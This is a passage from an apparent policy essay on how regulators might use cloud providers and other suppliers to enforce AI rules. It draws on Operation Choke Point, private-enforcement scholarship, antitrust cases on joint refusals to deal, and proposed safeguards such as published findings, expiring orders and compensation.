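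Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. district court allows payday lenders' due process claims to proceed* (2017) dates the operation to 2012. The Justice Department investigated banks and payment processors that served businesses it considered prone to fraud. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a main US bank regulator, had advised banks to consider the "reputational risk" of some merchants. According to the lawyer Adam Brandon, these included payday lenders, credit repair companies, online tobacco retailers and gambling sites. The payday lenders said that regulators used this guidance to make banks close their accounts.

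The government had a serious reason to focus on banks, since a fraudster needs a bank or payment processor to take money from victims' accounts, and one careless bank can serve many fraudsters. In January 2014, Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle allegations that it had ignored signs of fraud by merchants whose payments it handled. The FDIC's inspector general concluded in 2015 that the agency had played an inconsequential part in the Justice Department's operation.

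The lenders mainly complained that the regulators did not separate lawful businesses from fraudulent ones. Thompson (2016), in *Statement of David H. Thompson re Operation Choke Point*, told Congress on behalf of their trade association that the agencies had relied on "veiled threats and regulatory intimidation" instead of making public rules. CIR, a legal group that supported the lenders in court, similarly objected that officials should have prosecuted individual cases of fraud.

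The lenders sued the FDIC and two other bank regulators in June 2014. The court dismissed their claim under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, but allowed the due process claims to continue. The judge found that the lenders had adequately alleged a loss of their rights to bank accounts and "their chosen line of business", according to JD Supra.

The lenders had a harder time proving their loss. In early 2017 the judge refused to order the regulators to stop while the case continued. As Orrick (2017) explains, some lenders had lost accounts, but nearly all were still operating. The judge also doubted that the lenders could prove the regulators had caused the banks' decisions, according to a later Orrick article. The FDIC settled in 2019 (CIR's *FDIC Settles in Operation Choke Point Lawsuit* gives the lenders' side), so the case against it ended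 without a final ruling on whether its conduct was lawful. In 2025, two other bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, announced that they would stop examining banks for reputational risk.

The stigma-plus rule would probably give an AI developer little help until it was close to ruin. A developer that lost one of its four cloud providers because of an official's hints would still be in business, like the payday lenders. It could lose hundreds of millions of dollars and still fail the test.

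### Companies as public enforcers

Van Loo studies cases where the state openly requires large companies to police others. Facebook must monitor app developers' privacy practices, for example, and Citibank must audit call centres for deceptive sales. Such rules can greatly help a small agency. Goldman Sachs had about 950 compliance staff in 2016, while the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had 416 people to examine it and many other large banks.

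Van Loo expects these companies to be more independent than auditors. An auditor depends on fees from the company it checks, whereas Citibank pays the call centres it audits, so they have to please Citibank. His argument applies well to a bank that buys an AI model, but poorly to a cloud provider, which is paid by the developer and so has the same conflict of interest as an auditor.

The same conflict can make suppliers too lenient with large clients and too harsh with small ones. Suppose a cloud provider hears that a customer has broken a safety rule. Allowing for the chance that the accusation is false, it estimates that keeping the customer carries a 1% risk of a $100 million liability, an expected cost of $1 million. The provider will drop a start-up that brings in $50,000 a year in profit but keep a frontier developer that brings in $2 billion. An investigation might clear the start-up,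 but if it cost $200,000, it would use up four years of the provider's profit from that customer.

An enforcer may also gain by hurting a rival. Van Loo describes Amazon as notorious for studying the businesses it works with and then taking over what they do. If a cloud provider that trains its own models also audited a developer's safety tests, it could learn a lot about that developer's next product. Van Loo thinks a public agency or an independent inspector may be better when the information is this sensitive.

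Private enforcement is also hard for outsiders to examine. A company that decides whom to punish does not have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act or answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act. It may not be trying to enforce the rules. In one case Van Loo cites, a company's representative sent a telemarketer written warnings, then privately told the telemarketer that the warnings were only "so nobody can say that I never told them lol".

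Customers can punish a bad enforcer by leaving, but Van Loo doubts they will do so often, since switching is inconvenient and few people can judge a company's enforcement work. He has more confidence in regulators that check the enforcers. The CFPB, for example, found that credit reporting agencies were not properly monitoring the businesses that sent them data. Two years later it reported improvements and said that some of the agencies had stopped accepting data from businesses that broke the rules.

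That example shows that oversight can work, at least by the CFPB's account, but a weak regulator may lack the staff to copy it. It could still check three cloud providers more easily than thousands of their customers. Van Loo warns that regulators may therefore come to prefer industries dominated by a few large companies. Employees inside the enforcing company may also act as a check. *A Public Calling for Private Employees* proposes reforms to strengthen those who do regulatory work and face pressure from their employers. At a cloud provider, such an employee might have to recommend suspending the company's largest customer.

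Van Loo considers this kind of enforcement too new and too little studied for strong conclusions, and he does not endorse it outright. He also points out that the realistic alternative is sometimes no direct oversight.

### Joint refusals to deal

A company can usually choose its customers, but competitors that agree to refuse the same customer may break the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, even if their intentions are good. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court ruled against the designers and added that they could not have used a boycott to enforce the law even if the copying had been illegal.

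In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had told its members to cut their private telephone lines to two Texas brokerage firms and refused to tell the firms why. The Supreme Court accepted that securities law gave the exchange some authority to regulate its members' dealings. But it held that the exchange could not justify having its members collectively cut off the firms without giving the firms notice and a chance to respond.

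Courts now judge many joint refusals to deal by their effects instead of condemning them automatically. They are most suspicious when the companies control something a rival needs to compete. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft agreed to deny computing power to a developer, the developer would have few other suppliers, and all three sell competing models. But each could lawfully decide on its own to act on the same public finding. A regulator should therefore write to each provider separately instead of bringing them together to agree to act.

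A legal mandate reduces the risk because each provider obeys the state instead of an agreement with its competitors. But a state cannot let an industry decide whom to exclude without supervising it. Practising dentists controlled North Carolina's dental board, which sent at least 47 letters telling non-dentists who whitened teeth, and their suppliers, to stop. The board also warned shopping centres that such businesses were breaking the law. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held that competition law applied to the board because the state had not actively supervised it. An AI law would be less open to challenge under competition law if a public official made each decision and the providers carried it out.

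An independent standard can help where there is no mandate. An outside body would publish test results for each model, and each buyer would decide independently how to use them. This arrangement fails if competitors control the standard. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1988, makers of steel electrical conduit had recruited 230 people to join a standards association and vote against approving plastic conduit. A standards body for AI models would need its own money and experts, which would be expensive if developers could not supply them.

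### A circle of guardians

Braithwaite's more general answer to who should watch private enforcers is to arrange guardians in a circle, so that each holds all the others to account. The circle can include courts, auditors, ombudsmen, ministers, industry bodies and campaign groups, and more people join when accountability fails. In a hierarchy, by contrast, each guardian answers to a higher one, up to a sovereign parliament, and nobody remains to correct the guardian at the top if it fails.

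The regulated firm must also be able to escalate, as in Braithwaite's example of the union and the employer. Anthropic could escalate when the Department of War tried to turn the company's customers against it.

Braithwaite warns that the circle can fail if the only actors able to escalate want the same thing. Members of a network can even escape their own superiors' control. In his most extreme example, a police attaché at an embassy joins foreign colleagues in an assassination plot that her ambassador would find abhorrent. He thinks excessive regulation is the smaller danger in developing countries, where big business and ruling families are more likely to combine against regulation.

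The circle is harder to sustain in concentrated technology markets. Suppose a large cloud provider wrongly cuts off a start-up whose coding model competes with its own. Another provider might welcome the start-up's business, as Parler's next host did, which would be a real check on the first provider. But the other large providers also sell models and might be glad to see the start-up fail. They might also fear the accusation that scared the first provider. Customers would not know who was right, and a campaign group might support any action against an AI company. The courts are more independent but often slow.

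| Dispute | How quickly the pressure worked | What happened in court |
|---|---|---|
| Sheriff Dart and Backpage | 2 days | Injunction after 5 months |
| Vullo and the NRA | About 10 weeks from the meeting to Lloyd's announcement | No damages from Vullo after almost 8 years |
| Bank regulators and payday lenders | Varied by lender | Settlement with the FDIC after about 5 years |
| AWS and Parler | 1 day after the announcement | Judge refused to restore service 10 days after Parler sued |

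A frontier developer can pay lawyers and survive a five-month wait, but a start-up may run out of money first. The circle therefore protects the companies that need it least, unless public bodies help the rest. Braithwaite argues that strong states, markets and campaign groups support one another. Where a few companies control the market, courts and competition authorities have to do more to hold private enforcers to account.

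### Safeguards and their costs

A regulator should publish a finding before it asks anyone to act, as in the Quillon example, so that the developer has something specific to challenge. Publishing first takes time and warns the developer, which might release a model's weights before anyone can stop it, so regulators would need an exception for emergencies. A mistaken finding could still damage a developer's reputation for years.

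If voluntary help is not enough, the regulator should have to issue a binding order that both the supplier and the developer can appeal. The order would make the official who issues it responsible for the decision, and the law could protect suppliers who obey it against claims for breach of contract. Most regulators would need new legislation to issue such orders. A later government could use the power for worse purposes, and judges may defer to that government, especially on national security.

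Officials will still make informal requests, so they should have to publish them, with a delay if secrecy is essential. This would be a small burden, and officials who know that others will read their requests have a reason to leave out threats. In the Backpage case, a Visa employee remarked that the sheriff's staff should tone down their emails because the public could obtain them.

Suppliers that act alone should give written reasons. In 2019 the EU adopted a regulation that normally required app stores and online marketplaces to give business users reasons and 30 days' notice before ending their service. The European Commission proposed repealing it in 2025, partly because newer laws overlap with it. Detailed reasons can help a dishonest customer avoid detection next time, so a supplier may need to show some evidence only to a judge or an independent reviewer. Thirty days' notice is also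 too long if a model is attacking other computers.

Orders should also expire, perhaps after 72 hours in an emergency and 90 days otherwise, unless officials renew them with fresh evidence. But a developer might wait for a short order to expire, and each renewal takes time that officials could spend on other cases.

Large suppliers should also publish how many customers they restrict, why, and how many win an appeal. Apple agreed to publish yearly figures on its App Store as part of a settlement with developers. Its report for 2022 lists 18,412 appeals against app removals and 616 apps restored after an appeal, or about 3%. The low rate could mean that Apple makes few mistakes or that it seldom reverses the ones it makes. Separate figures for large developers, small developers and Apple's competitors would be more useful. Statistics like these would be much less informative for frontier AI,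 where a cloud provider might suspend only one developer in several years.

Compensation would repay at least some of the harm from a wrongful cutoff. The state should pay if it ordered the cutoff, and the supplier should pay if it acted alone and without good reason. American courts often require a party seeking a preliminary injunction to post a bond, which can compensate the other side if the injunction proves wrong. A competitor that asks a cloud provider to suspend a developer could have to post a similar bond.

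The cost of compensating developers could make officials too cautious. In the earlier example of a $500 million computing limit, the state would expect to pay $25 million for each order, even after a full reply and an audit. That is 25 times California's maximum penalty for one violation. The state could instead pay only when officials had ignored evidence in the developer's favour, but developers would then bear the cost of officials' honest mistakes.
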